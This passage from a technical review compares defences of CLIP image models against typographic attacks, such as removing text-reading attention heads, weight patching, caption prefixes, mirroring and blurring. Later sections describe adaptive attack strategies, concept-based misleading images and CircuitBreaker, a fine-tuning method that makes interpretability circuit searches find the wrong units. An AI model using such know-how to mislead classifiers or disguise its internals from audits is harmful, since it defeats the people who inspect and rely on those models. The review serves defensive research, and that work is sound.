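Suppressing any late heads might work as a defence, because the late layers write most of the embedding. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each as large as the set selected by the Clarity Score. On attacked images, the average effect of suppressing a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points of accuracy to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Suppressing the heads selected by the Clarity Score raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best of the 20 random sets in every model. The margin was only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG, but suppressing random sets in that model lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points on average. These results are better evidence that the choice of units matters than those of the traffic-light experiment.

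It is less clear whether the heads respond to words in particular. Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with scrambled letters instead of real words and got a similar ranking of heads, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the Base model and 0.79 in ViT-H. The score therefore finds heads that respond to the shapes of writing, whether or not the writing means anything. This is probably good for a defence, since the attacker chooses the word.

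When solid or blank borders replaced the text, the resulting ranking of heads was nearly useless in ViT-H. In the Base model, it predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as the ranking from real text did (0.55 compared with 0.57). Some of the heads selected in the Base model may respond to anything conspicuous at the edge of a picture, as one would expect when the score measures how much a patch stands out.

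### Suppressing a head only when its output is large

Suppressing a head on every picture lowers accuracy even on pictures that contain no text. The abstract of the label-free paper reports a loss of up to 1% in clean accuracy, which is true of the five-model average but not of every model. With the Clarity Score, ViT-bigG loses 2.9 points on the half of the clean images that Liu and colleagues used to evaluate the gate described below, and 3.3 points on the full set. In the same sentence as the average loss, the abstract reports an improvement of up to 46.9%, which is the largest gain for one model on one test set (ViT-H went from 63 to 138 correct answers out of 160 on Disentangling).

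To reduce the cost, Liu and colleagues suppress a selected head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually large. For each selected head they record the length $\varphi$ of that contribution on ordinary pictures and compute its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On a new picture, they suppress the head if

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta.$$

Say a head's contribution has a mean length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\theta$ is 1.5. The cutoff is then 2.6. If a picture with a sticky note produces a contribution of 2.9, the gate suppresses the head, but it leaves the head active if another picture produces 2.3.

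In ViT-bigG, where $\theta$ is 1.5, the gate cuts the clean loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. It also gives up some of the protection, as the accuracies on the full test sets show (in percent):

| ViT-bigG | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.4 | 60.9 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| Clarity Score | 82.1 | 74.7 | 83.1 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| Clarity Score with gate | 84.9 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 76.9 |
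| Text Attribution Score | 84.7 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 70.0 | 80.3 |

The gate reduces performance by four to nine points on RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT. For this model, the Text Attribution Score without a gate looks like the better choice unless the attacks resemble those in Disentangling, because it loses only 0.7 points on clean images and does better on the other three attacked sets.

The gate is also less selective than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that clean pictures rarely trigger it. They chose $\theta$ separately for each model and ranking, and in four of the ten cases they chose 0.25, the lowest value they tried. If the lengths roughly follow a normal distribution, a head exceeds that cutoff on about 40% of ordinary pictures. They chose $\theta$ to maximise accuracy on attacked images without counting clean accuracy, which makes low values likely.

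### What still needs labels or made-up attacks

The methods differ in how much a user has to know in advance:

| Step | Images for scoring | How Liu and colleagues set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Unlabelled, with added words | One standard deviation by default, or a calibration set |
| Clarity Score | Unlabelled | Fixed at one standard deviation |
| Text Attribution Score with transcoders | Unlabelled, with added words | Tuned on a small set of synthetic attacks |
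| Gate | Unlabelled, without text | Accuracy on half of ImageNet-100-Text-D |

Only the Clarity Score without the gate needs neither labels nor examples of attacks. The gate needs labels because measuring accuracy requires the true class of each picture. The gated defence was also tuned on the same style of attack as one of its four tests, though Liu and colleagues checked it on the half they hadn't used for tuning and found about the same gains.

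### Tracing connections instead of heads

Żukowska and colleagues also avoid labelling the objects when they search for an attack circuit, but they need to know the attack, because Vi-CD requires pairs of pictures with and without each word. They used 160 pairs to compute the directions they subtract. They chose their 13 attack words from a list of 29, and the choice matters, because "orange" in large letters fooled their undefended model on 56.5% of pictures and "projectile" never did.

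The attack success rates fell by more than 90%, partly because the researchers strengthened the intervention until the rate had dropped by 90%, then recorded the accuracy at that strength. The accuracy on attacked images is therefore more informative, and it rose by about 15 points for large text. When they intervened on connections outside the circuit as a control, the attack success rate didn't fall until accuracy had begun to collapse, and in some settings the success rate rose.

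Żukowska and colleagues most likely found circuits with each of three styles of text (large, small and around the border of the picture) but tested all of them on large text. They report an undefended success rate of between 39% and 40% for all three styles. But when they measured the styles separately, the 12 words for which they give detailed results succeeded on average 39% of the time in large text, 61% in small text and 67% around the border. If they did test only on large text, nobody has measured how well the defence works against the two stronger attacks. Circuits found with one style would also protect against another, though those found with border text would reduce clean accuracy more.

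Connections may also be harder to identify consistently than heads. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their searches for ordinary object classes, using 128 images each time, only about a third of the connections appeared in at least nine runs out of ten. Connections starting at attention heads were the least consistent. The Clarity Score ranks heads much more reproducibly. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between rankings from different samples of 1,000 images, and of about 0.99 after retraining the Base model's transcoders from scratch.

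## Other defences, compared with circuit removal

Researchers were defending CLIP against typographic attacks before anyone had removed a text-reading circuit from it, using methods that don't require knowing which heads or neurons read text. Circuit removal weakens the effect of written words inside the image encoder. The other defences alter the picture before CLIP processes it, retrain the encoder, change the embedding after it leaves the encoder, or change the captions.

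### Projecting the embedding or retraining the encoder

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and multiplied their outputs by a learned matrix $W$. This shortens each embedding from 512 numbers to 256, and CLIP then compares the shortened versions:

$$s = \frac{Wx \cdot Wy}{\lVert Wx\rVert\,\lVert Wy\rVert}.$$

If an added word changes the embedding by $w$, and $w$ lies entirely in the directions that $W$ discards, then $Ww = 0$ and the attack has no effect.

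$W$ was trained on ImageNet photographs with words added to them, half the time random strings of letters. Training makes the embedding of a photograph with a word on it more similar to the embeddings of the same photograph without the word and of the object's caption. It also weakens the match between a word shown in an image and the same word given as text. A penalty, $\lVert I - WW^{\mathsf T}\rVert$, keeps the rows of $W$ perpendicular and of length 1, so that the projection doesn't distort the directions it keeps. Without the penalty, accuracy on clean ImageNet images was only 12.9%.

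The projection raised accuracy on the Disentangling photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%. But on ImageNet pictures with typed words, it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 40.6%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%. The gap between clean and attacked images shrank by 14 points, but nearly half of that came from the drop in clean accuracy.

PAINT changes the image encoder itself. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, first fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of scenes with the wrong scene name typed on them. Fine-tuning on one task often damages a model's performance on others, so they mixed the original weights $\theta_{\text{zs}}$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

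$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zs}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.35$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.60 ends up at 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by testing different values on held-out images from both the new task and ImageNet. Earlier research had found that models which share part of their training often stay accurate along the straight line between their weights. This isn't obvious, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

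PAINT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Large model on 110 photographed attacks by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. None of the objects or written words in those photographs were among the scene classes used for fine-tuning.

### Adding a learned word to the caption

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) changed only the captions. They trained one vector that the text encoder treats as an extra word before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The image embedding still encodes the written word, but the new captions are less similar to it.

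Training uses pairs of images, one clean and one with a wrong label typed on it, and minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(\text{true class} \mid \text{attacked image}) + 3\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{DP}}\big).$$

The first term rewards the right answer under attack. The second penalises any difference between the class probabilities for the clean image without the prefix ($p$) and with it ($p_{\text{DP}}$). When Azuma and Matsui left out the second term, average clean accuracy over ten datasets fell from 60.9% to 55.4%. Average accuracy on photographed attacks fell from 64.5% with one prefix word to 48.1% with three.

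Because the prefix doesn't depend on the image encoder's weights, it also works in systems built on CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, which finds and names objects in a picture, and typed a wrong label inside each object's box. When they gave RegionCLIP the correct boxes, the prefix raised its average precision on COCO, a standard detection dataset, from 25.0 to 41.0. When RegionCLIP proposed its own boxes, average precision rose only from 11.0 to 14.4 with the prefix.

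### Mirroring the picture

A dog still looks like a dog when the picture is mirrored, but the word "cat" becomes hard to read. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) uses this difference in a defence called MirrorCLIP, which requires no training. MirrorCLIP encodes each picture twice, once as it is ($X$) and once flipped left to right ($X^f$). The two embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for clean pictures and 0.82 for pictures with added text.

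MirrorCLIP treats a coordinate as visual if it has the same sign in both embeddings. It then adds the visual coordinates of the original to the flipped embedding:

$$X^v = X^f + X \odot M^v,$$

where $M^v$ is 1 for visual coordinates and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If $X = (0.5, -0.3, 0.4)$ and $X^f = (0.4, -0.2, -0.1)$, only the third coordinate changes sign, so $X^v = (0.9, -0.5, -0.1)$.

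The table shows why Wang and colleagues didn't skip the mask and classify the flipped picture on its own. It gives average accuracy in percent for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The figures for attacked pictures cover ten typed and three photographed test sets. For the last column, Wang and colleagues flipped every attacked picture beforehand, which roughly simulates an attacker who uses mirror writing.

| Embedding used | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, flipped beforehand |
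|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 61.6 | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| Flipped picture | 61.4 | 56.0 | 37.6 |
| MirrorCLIP | 62.0 | 54.4 | 50.3 |

Flipping alone is 1.6 points better than MirrorCLIP against normal writing, but mirror writing defeats it completely. MirrorCLIP avoids this, but is still less accurate than undefended CLIP against mirror writing (50.3% against 56.0%). An attacker who knows which system is in use would still do more damage to undefended CLIP.

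MirrorCLIP is also weak against words that look the same in a mirror. It raised accuracy by only 5.3 points for five such words, including "mom" and "noon". An attacker can rarely use such a word, because it has to favour a wrong caption on the user's list.

### Blurring the text

The most direct defence is to find the writing in an image and hide it. To compare this with Dyslexify, Hufe and colleagues used PaddleOCR, an existing text detector, and heavily blurred each box it found. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong labels typed on them.

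| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

Blurring outperforms Dyslexify in every model, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changes clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Adding Dyslexify to blurring doesn't help and usually lowers accuracy by about a point, apparently because blurring leaves little text for the removed heads to process.

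Blurring hides only the words that the text detector finds. This test suits a detector well because the labels are in ordinary typefaces. Hufe and colleagues didn't try blurring on handwritten sticky notes or on pictures where the lettering is part of the scene.

### Suppressing learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. If $h$ is the activation, $f_k$ the strength of feature $k$ and $d_k$ its direction, then

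$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k, \qquad h' = h - f_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $h'$ is the activation after removing feature $k$. If a head writes both the lettering on a sign and the sign's colour into the class token, this operation could in principle remove the lettering and keep the colour. Removing the head would lose both. It resembles the subtraction that Żukowska and colleagues used, except that their directions came from pairs of pictures with and without a particular word. (Liu and colleagues also learned sparse features, but only to choose heads, which they then suppressed whole.)

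Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the activations of CLIP's image encoder and suppressed selected features. This improved results on typographic attacks and on two other tasks in which CLIP confuses one attribute with another, including Waterbirds. Suppression worked best in the middle layers, and the paper reported state-of-the-art protection against typographic attacks. Hufe, who also co-wrote this paper, didn't include its method in the Dyslexify comparisons, so it's unclear whether suppressing individual features protects CLIP better than removing whole heads.

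Feature suppression is more like circuit removal than PAINT, because it doesn't change CLIP's weights and acts on identifiable parts of the computation. But it does need training to learn the features, and someone still has to decide which ones represent text.

### Defences tested on the same model

The older defences have all been tested on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two results columns are averages over ten datasets, the first for clean images and the second for images with typed attacks. The other three columns cover photographed attacks. The MirrorCLIP figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Azuma and Matsui.

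| Defence | Clean | Typed attacks | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Learned projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| MirrorCLIP | 62.0 | 50.1 | 73.9 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

(Wang and colleagues print MirrorCLIP's results for Disentangling and the PAINT photographs the other way round. But 67.27% is 74 out of 110 and 73.89% is 133 out of 180, and neither percentage is possible for the other set.)

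The learned projection does best on the photographs that its inventors took, but it loses 12 points on clean images. PAINT does much better on typed attacks, which resemble its training images, than on Disentangling or RTA-100. MirrorCLIP has the best overall results without learning from attacked images. Its seven-point lead over Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 is too large to be due to chance.

Azuma and Matsui count 171 images and 19 categories in Disentangling, while Materzyńska and colleagues count 180 images and 20 objects. Both totals are consistent with nine photographs per object. These could be eight with different attack words and one without a word, which supports the earlier guess that the full set contains 20 unattacked images.

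Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify, which isn't in this table, with Defense-Prefix on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. They trained the prefix themselves on ImageNet-100 pictures with typed labels. The figures are again percentages.

| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Disentangling | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| PAINT photographs | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
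| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

Dyslexify classifies more images correctly than Defense-Prefix on two of the three attacked sets, but its lead on the PAINT photographs is only five out of 110. The other two differences are real. Dyslexify classifies 88 more of the 1,000 RTA-100 images correctly, while on Disentangling, Defense-Prefix gets 149 of 180 right and Dyslexify gets 109.

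Nobody has explained the reversal. Defense-Prefix also made its largest gain on Disentangling in Azuma and Matsui's tests, so the result probably isn't due to how Hufe and colleagues trained it. It also doesn't seem to be a general weakness of switching off heads, since doing so with Liu and colleagues' rankings worked far better than Dyslexify on the same photographs. RTA-100 has more images and many more attack words than Disentangling, so it is the better guide to performance on new attacks.

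Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify have similar accuracy on clean images. Defense-Prefix gained 1.9 points on ImageNet-100, and Hufe and colleagues suggest this was because it had trained on those classes. It lost twice as much accuracy as Dyslexify on aircraft, but about half as much on food.

### Why other figures can't be ranked

PAINT's measured improvement depends heavily on the test conditions. Ilharco and colleagues reported a gain of 41 points on their 110 photographs, using the Large model and making it choose between only two captions, the object and the written word. Azuma and Matsui found a gain of eight points on the same photographs, but they used ViT-B/32 with captions for all the objects and words in the set, and fine-tuned on different images. The two-way choice makes the improvement look larger, as it did in the traffic-light experiment.

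Undefended models also differ greatly in their accuracy under attack. On RTA-100, Dyslexify raises the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 by 12.0 points to 68.3%, while MirrorCLIP raises that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by 18.2 points to 64.9%. Dyslexify ranks higher by final accuracy, and MirrorCLIP by improvement. Neither ranking is sound, because the two models differ in both patch size and training data, which affect how strongly text misleads them. A defence also has more errors to correct in a model that text misleads more often.

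### What each defence requires

| Defence | Needed beforehand | Part changed | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned projection | Labelled images with added words; training | Both embeddings | One small multiplication |
| PAINT | Labelled images with wrong labels; training | Image encoder's weights | None |
| Defense-Prefix | Labelled images with wrong labels; training | Captions | None |
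| MirrorCLIP | Nothing | Image embedding | A second encoding |
| Blurring | A ready-made text detector | Picture | Text detection |
| Feature suppression | Images; training; a choice of features | Activations | Depends on the implementation |
| Dyslexify | Labelled images with and without added words | Heads' output to the class token | None |

Dyslexify needs no training, but it isn't always faster than Defense-Prefix. On one H200 processor, Hufe and colleagues needed about four hours to train Defense-Prefix for the Base model, nearly four times as long as Dyslexify took. For the Large model, the two took about the same time. Dyslexify needs less memory, and runs on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even for models with over a billion parameters. Hufe and colleagues write that Defense-Prefix runs out of memory on anything larger than ViT-L, presumably meaning on that card, since they also report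 an 11-hour training time for ViT-H on the H200.

The defences need different kinds of access to the model, which matters more in some settings. Blurring needs only the picture. MirrorCLIP and the learned projection need only the embeddings, so they could work with a CLIP model that someone else hosts. PAINT requires the weights, and Dyslexify requires control over the heads while the model runs. Defense-Prefix requires a way to insert a new vector into the text encoder. According to *QuISE* (2026), Defense-Prefix also depends on captions built around class names, which open-ended questions about a picture don't have.

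A user who keeps the original model and pictures can reverse any of these defences, some more easily than others. Suppose a company has stored the embeddings of ten million photographs. With Defense-Prefix, it can use the same embeddings for both kinds of search, adding the prefix to find objects and leaving it out to find written words. The learned projection is nearly as convenient, because the company can apply the matrix to embeddings it already has. PAINT and Dyslexify would require encoding all ten million photographs again. If the company later wanted to search for text and hadn't kept the old embeddings, it would have to encode them a third time.

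### Which advantages belong to circuit removal

Hufe and colleagues present Dyslexify as the first defence that doesn't use gradients. Their list of earlier defences leaves out MirrorCLIP, which appeared at NeurIPS the year before and doesn't use gradients either. Blurring also needs no gradients from CLIP. So training-free defences in general have the benefits of leaving the weights intact, protecting models that are too large to fine-tune and avoiding overfitting to a training set. Dyslexify only partly avoids overfitting, because it uses labelled images with typed attacks to decide which heads to remove.

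Removing heads has the particular advantage of needing neither training nor extra computation per image. MirrorCLIP roughly doubles the computation needed for encoding, and blurring requires running a text detector for every classification. PAINT and Defense-Prefix add no computation per image but require training. Circuit removal also provides evidence about how CLIP processes text in images, which is useful for research but doesn't by itself protect against attacks.

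Removing heads has not yet been shown to protect better than other defences. Blurring beats Dyslexify on typed labels, Defense-Prefix beats it on one of the two photographed sets where the difference is clear, and Hufe and colleagues didn't test it against MirrorCLIP. Removing heads makes most sense for someone who controls the model and has very many pictures to encode. For a few thousand pictures, or a model that someone else hosts, mirroring or blurring is simpler.

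## What circuit removal costs and how it could fail

A model that is harder to mislead with text also makes less use of correct text. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on IIIT5K, a set of images that each show a single word. For each image, CLIP had to pick the right word from a list by comparing captions, as in zero-shot classification. The table gives results for the shorter of two lists, with 50 words per image. The last column shows the share of the accuracy gap between clean and attacked ImageNet-100 pictures that the same defence closed.

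| Model | Words read correctly (%) | Share of reading lost | Share of attack gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.5 → 25.0 | 55% | 70% |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 46% | 74% |
| ViT-H/14 | 63.5 → 51.3 | 19% | 73% |
| ViT-g/14 | 65.1 → 51.4 | 21% | 62% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 74.8 → 54.5 | 27% | 74% |

The loss ranges from 8 to 30 percentage points across both lists. The Base model loses more than half of its reading ability, while ViT-H loses a fifth and gets slightly more protection. So a defence can work without removing most of a model's ability to read.

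This is possible because IIIT5K images are filled by the word, so the correct word's label only has to score higher than the labels for other words. In a typographic attack, the written word's label has to score higher than the label for an object that is also in the picture. Dyslexify weakens the word's effect on the embedding, and the remaining effect can be enough to identify the word in IIIT5K but too small for the attack to succeed.

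None of the five models stopped reading altogether. Guessing among 50 words would give 2%, and even the defended Base model scores 25%.

### Why object accuracy hides the loss

Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 changed by less than one percentage point in every model, because the test hardly requires reading text. The candidate captions name animals and objects, and a model can classify most pictures by shape, colour and texture.

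The Base model lost 30.5 points of accuracy on IIIT5K. Suppose it lost as much on every set of pictures where the answer depends on written text. If such pictures made up 1% of a collection, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, well within the one-point loss that Dyslexify allows. If they made up half, it would fall by about 15 points.

The formal goal that Liu and colleagues set for these defences has the same blind spot. They look for the smallest circuit $C$ that satisfies two conditions:

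$$\min_C |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{attacked}}(C) < \epsilon_1, \quad L_{\text{clean}}(C) < \epsilon_2.$$

Both losses measure errors in naming the object, so removing a circuit could satisfy both conditions and still leave CLIP unable to read at all. Anyone who needs CLIP to keep some reading ability has to add a third condition and test it separately.

Many tasks require a model to read text in images. The wording can distinguish a "no left turn" sign from a "no parking" sign, and two medicines from the same manufacturer may come in boxes that differ only in the printed name. Text can also be needed to tell shop fronts, book covers and screenshots apart.

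Hufe and colleagues say their defended models aren't suitable for applications that benefit from reading text, and recommend them for safety-critical uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading it. Those uses aren't always easy to identify. Hufe and colleagues list content moderation among CLIP's safety-relevant applications, and concern about attacks on detectors of hateful content also motivated *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025). A misleading word could make such a detector pass a hateful picture. But if the hateful part is a slogan written over an ordinary photograph, a detector without the circuit reads less well and is more likely to miss it.

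Suppressing the heads only when their output is unusually large protects accuracy on pictures without text, but a road sign can trigger the suppression just as a sticky note can. It is safer to use the original model for questions about text and the defended one for questions about objects, though this means encoding some pictures twice.

### Units that do more than one job

Removing a circuit may damage abilities other than reading. If a unit responds both to writing and to something unrelated, silencing it affects how the model processes both.

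Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that this kind of sharing is common among the neurons in CLIP's MLPs (single units, not the channels of a convolutional network). These neurons are hard to study because they add almost nothing directly to the image embedding, and switching one off reveals little because others encode the same concept and compensate.

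They therefore measured what each neuron contributes through later attention heads. Let $p_i$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $w_n$ the vector that it writes there. Head $h$ in a later layer $\ell'$ gives position $i$ a share $a_i^{\ell',h}$ of the class token's attention and passes on what it finds through a fixed matrix $W^{\ell',h}$. The neuron's second-order effect on the embedding is

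$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell' > \ell}\,\sum_{h}\,\sum_{i} p_i\, a_i^{\ell',h}\; P\,W^{\ell',h}\,w_n,$$

where $\ell$ is the neuron's own layer and $P$ is CLIP's final linear map.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, each neuron has a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect always points in roughly the same direction. This direction lies in the space that images share with captions, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a sum of a few phrases. The phrases for a single neuron are often unrelated. One neuron in layer 9 is associated with stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff, and it pushes the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

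They didn't remove a text circuit, so their work doesn't test a defence against typographic attacks. It is most relevant to methods that silence whole neurons, like the one used in the traffic-light experiment, although that experiment probably used a ResNet.

Attention heads may be easier to separate. Liu and colleagues report that nearly all the concepts they find in a given head are of one type, either written text or visual content. They leave heads in the middle of the ranking unassigned, so they don't claim that every head fits into one group.

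The formula shows why even a specialised head can carry other information. The sum has one term for each later head, so removing a head deletes that head's term for every neuron in earlier layers. If the head attends to a patch that shows both a word and part of a dog, it can pass on some of the information those neurons added about the dog.

Yet the measured losses on clean pictures are small. One likely reason is that the removed heads mostly attend to the class token when there is no text, so they take little information from the picture. If so, the losses should be greater on pictures that contain harmless text, where the heads are active. An average over all clean pictures wouldn't show this.

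An average can also hide damage to a single class. If accuracy on one of ImageNet-100's classes fell from 80% to 20% and the others stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop by 0.6 points. Damage from shared units could be concentrated in this way, since a neuron's effect is concentrated on so few images. Measuring accuracy for each class would show whether it is.

Redundancy is another possible reason for the small losses. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages and let the rest of the network run, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. Accuracy was 29.6% when they instead averaged out only the neurons' second-order effects, without letting later layers respond. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for missing earlier ones.

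Self-repair helps to preserve object recognition, but it could also restore part of the word that the removed heads would have supplied.

### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

The sticky notes and typed labels in the standard test sets weren't designed to defeat circuit removal. Researchers who study adversarial attacks normally expect a defence to face adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind. Hufe and colleagues accept this standard but say they can't apply it. They argue that typographic attacks are not differentiable, so nobody can optimise one directly against Dyslexify.

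Many attacks on image classifiers change the pixels in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that most increases the error. A word can't change in small steps from "pot" to "pan", so an attack on text has no gradient to follow from one word to the next.

An attacker can try different words, sizes and placements, run the defended model on each version, and keep one that works. This requires only the model's answers. Trying 50 words in ten places on one picture takes 500 runs, far fewer than Dyslexify needs to find attention heads by trial and error.

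Access isn't a serious obstacle for an attacker either, because Hufe and colleagues have released their defended models. The attacker can download one and test as many versions of an attack as they like before using any.

The choice of word matters for undefended models, as Żukowska and colleagues found with "orange" and "projectile". *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* proposes strategies for more effective attacks on CLIP, using ImageNet class names as the attack words. An attacker can search such a list without gradients.

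Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that someone might craft inputs that make the circuit's heads attend more to the picture, which would strengthen attacks on ordinary CLIP models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that adaptive tests are infeasible. Someone who could find writing that these heads notice more could presumably also look for writing that other heads pick up. The IIIT5K results show that there is something to find, since every defended model can still read many words. (The patch tokens, which Dyslexify leaves alone, are a separate route for systems that use them.)

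How much an adaptive attacker would gain depends on whether different words fool the model on the same pictures. Suppose each word fools a defended model on 5% of pictures, and the attacker can try 20 words on each picture. If every word works on the same pictures, trying all 20 still fools the model on only 5%. If success with one word is independent of success with the others, at least one word works on $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of the pictures. The real rate is probably between 5% and 64%, but it can't be worked out from the usual results, which are averages over words chosen in advance.

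A fair test would give the attacker the same number of attempts against the original and defended models and count the pictures on which at least one attempt succeeds. No such test of circuit removal seems to have been published. The closest test of another defence is the mirror-writing test of MirrorCLIP, which tried a single fixed change instead of searching for one that worked.

Knowledge of a model's internal units can also help an attacker who doesn't put writing in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for neurons that push CLIP towards a wrong class and identified the unrelated concepts those neurons respond to. They then had a language model write scene descriptions that combined these concepts with the true object, and an image generator drew the scenes. The researchers call the attack "optimization-free".

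On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs made this way fooled a classifier choosing between "dog" and "deer", compared with 0.3 when the neurons were picked at random. For four other pairs of classes, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. These tests used ordinary CLIP, with its text-reading heads intact, but the misleading evidence consists of objects and scenery, so there is little reason to expect that removing those heads would stop the attack.

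### Whether another search would find the same circuit

Circuit removal also relies on the search having found the right units, not ones that merely reflect a few example pictures.

The method of Anani and colleagues, which comes with a guarantee, repeats the search many times, leaving out each picture with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ in each run. It keeps only the neurons that appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. For example, with 1,000 runs and $\tau = 0.95$, it keeps a neuron that appears in 990 runs and drops one that appears in 700.

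For the neurons that pass, they prove that the result would stay the same after up to $r$ changes to the full set of examples, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one picture:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

Their usual settings for image models are $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$. With these values, $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6$ is about 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a single change. Leaving out 90% of the pictures each time would raise the guarantee to five changes, but each search would have far fewer pictures to use.

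The search method considerably affects which neurons end up in a circuit and how well the circuit works. For the class "digital watch", the ordinary search included neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and the stricter one dropped them. Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in a ResNet by switching off everything outside the circuit. The best ordinary circuits kept 70% of the neurons and recognised 83% of the pictures, while the best stable circuits, found by the stricter search, kept 34% and recognised 95%.

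The accuracy figures may be misleading because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A network that predicts "digital watch" too often would also score well on this test, which may be why the circuits beat the full model's 78%. The test also measures whether a circuit is sufficient on its own, but a defence depends on what happens when the circuit is removed.

Anani and colleagues did not test a typographic defence, and they leave multimodal models such as CLIP for later research. Repeating the search for text-reading heads with fewer or different pictures gave fairly encouraging results.

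However, a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every example shows a word on a yellow note, a neuron that responds to yellow paper will appear in the circuit no matter how many pictures the search leaves out. Only examples with different kinds of writing on different surfaces can expose that mistake.

### Models that someone has altered

The search can also go wrong if someone has tampered with the model. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes CircuitBreaker, a method of fine-tuning image classifiers so that a circuit search finds different units while accuracy stays the same.

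The search they attacked starts from one channel of a convolutional network and ranks the kernels (small filters connecting one channel to another) in earlier layers by their influence on it. A kernel's score is the average of $|w \cdot \partial f/\partial w|$ over its weights $w$, where $f$ is the channel's activation. CircuitBreaker fine-tunes the network with a combined loss,

$$\alpha L_{\text{fool}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{keep}}.$$

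The first term has two parts. One preserves the kind of image the chosen channel responds to, and the other pushes the original top kernels down the ranking. For a top kernel with score $s_1$ and another kernel with score $s_2$, the ranking penalty is $\max(s_1 - s_2,\, 0)$. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5, and it is zero once the top kernel no longer scores higher. The second term penalises any change in the network's predictions.

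Nanfack and colleagues tried this on ten channels in each of three layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. In the layers before the chosen channel's layer, the new rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones, while AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 56.5%. An earlier attack of theirs, which changed only the images that best activate each channel, had left the rankings mostly intact. The manipulation was harder when they targeted several circuits at once, so the results don't show that someone could disguise every circuit in a model.

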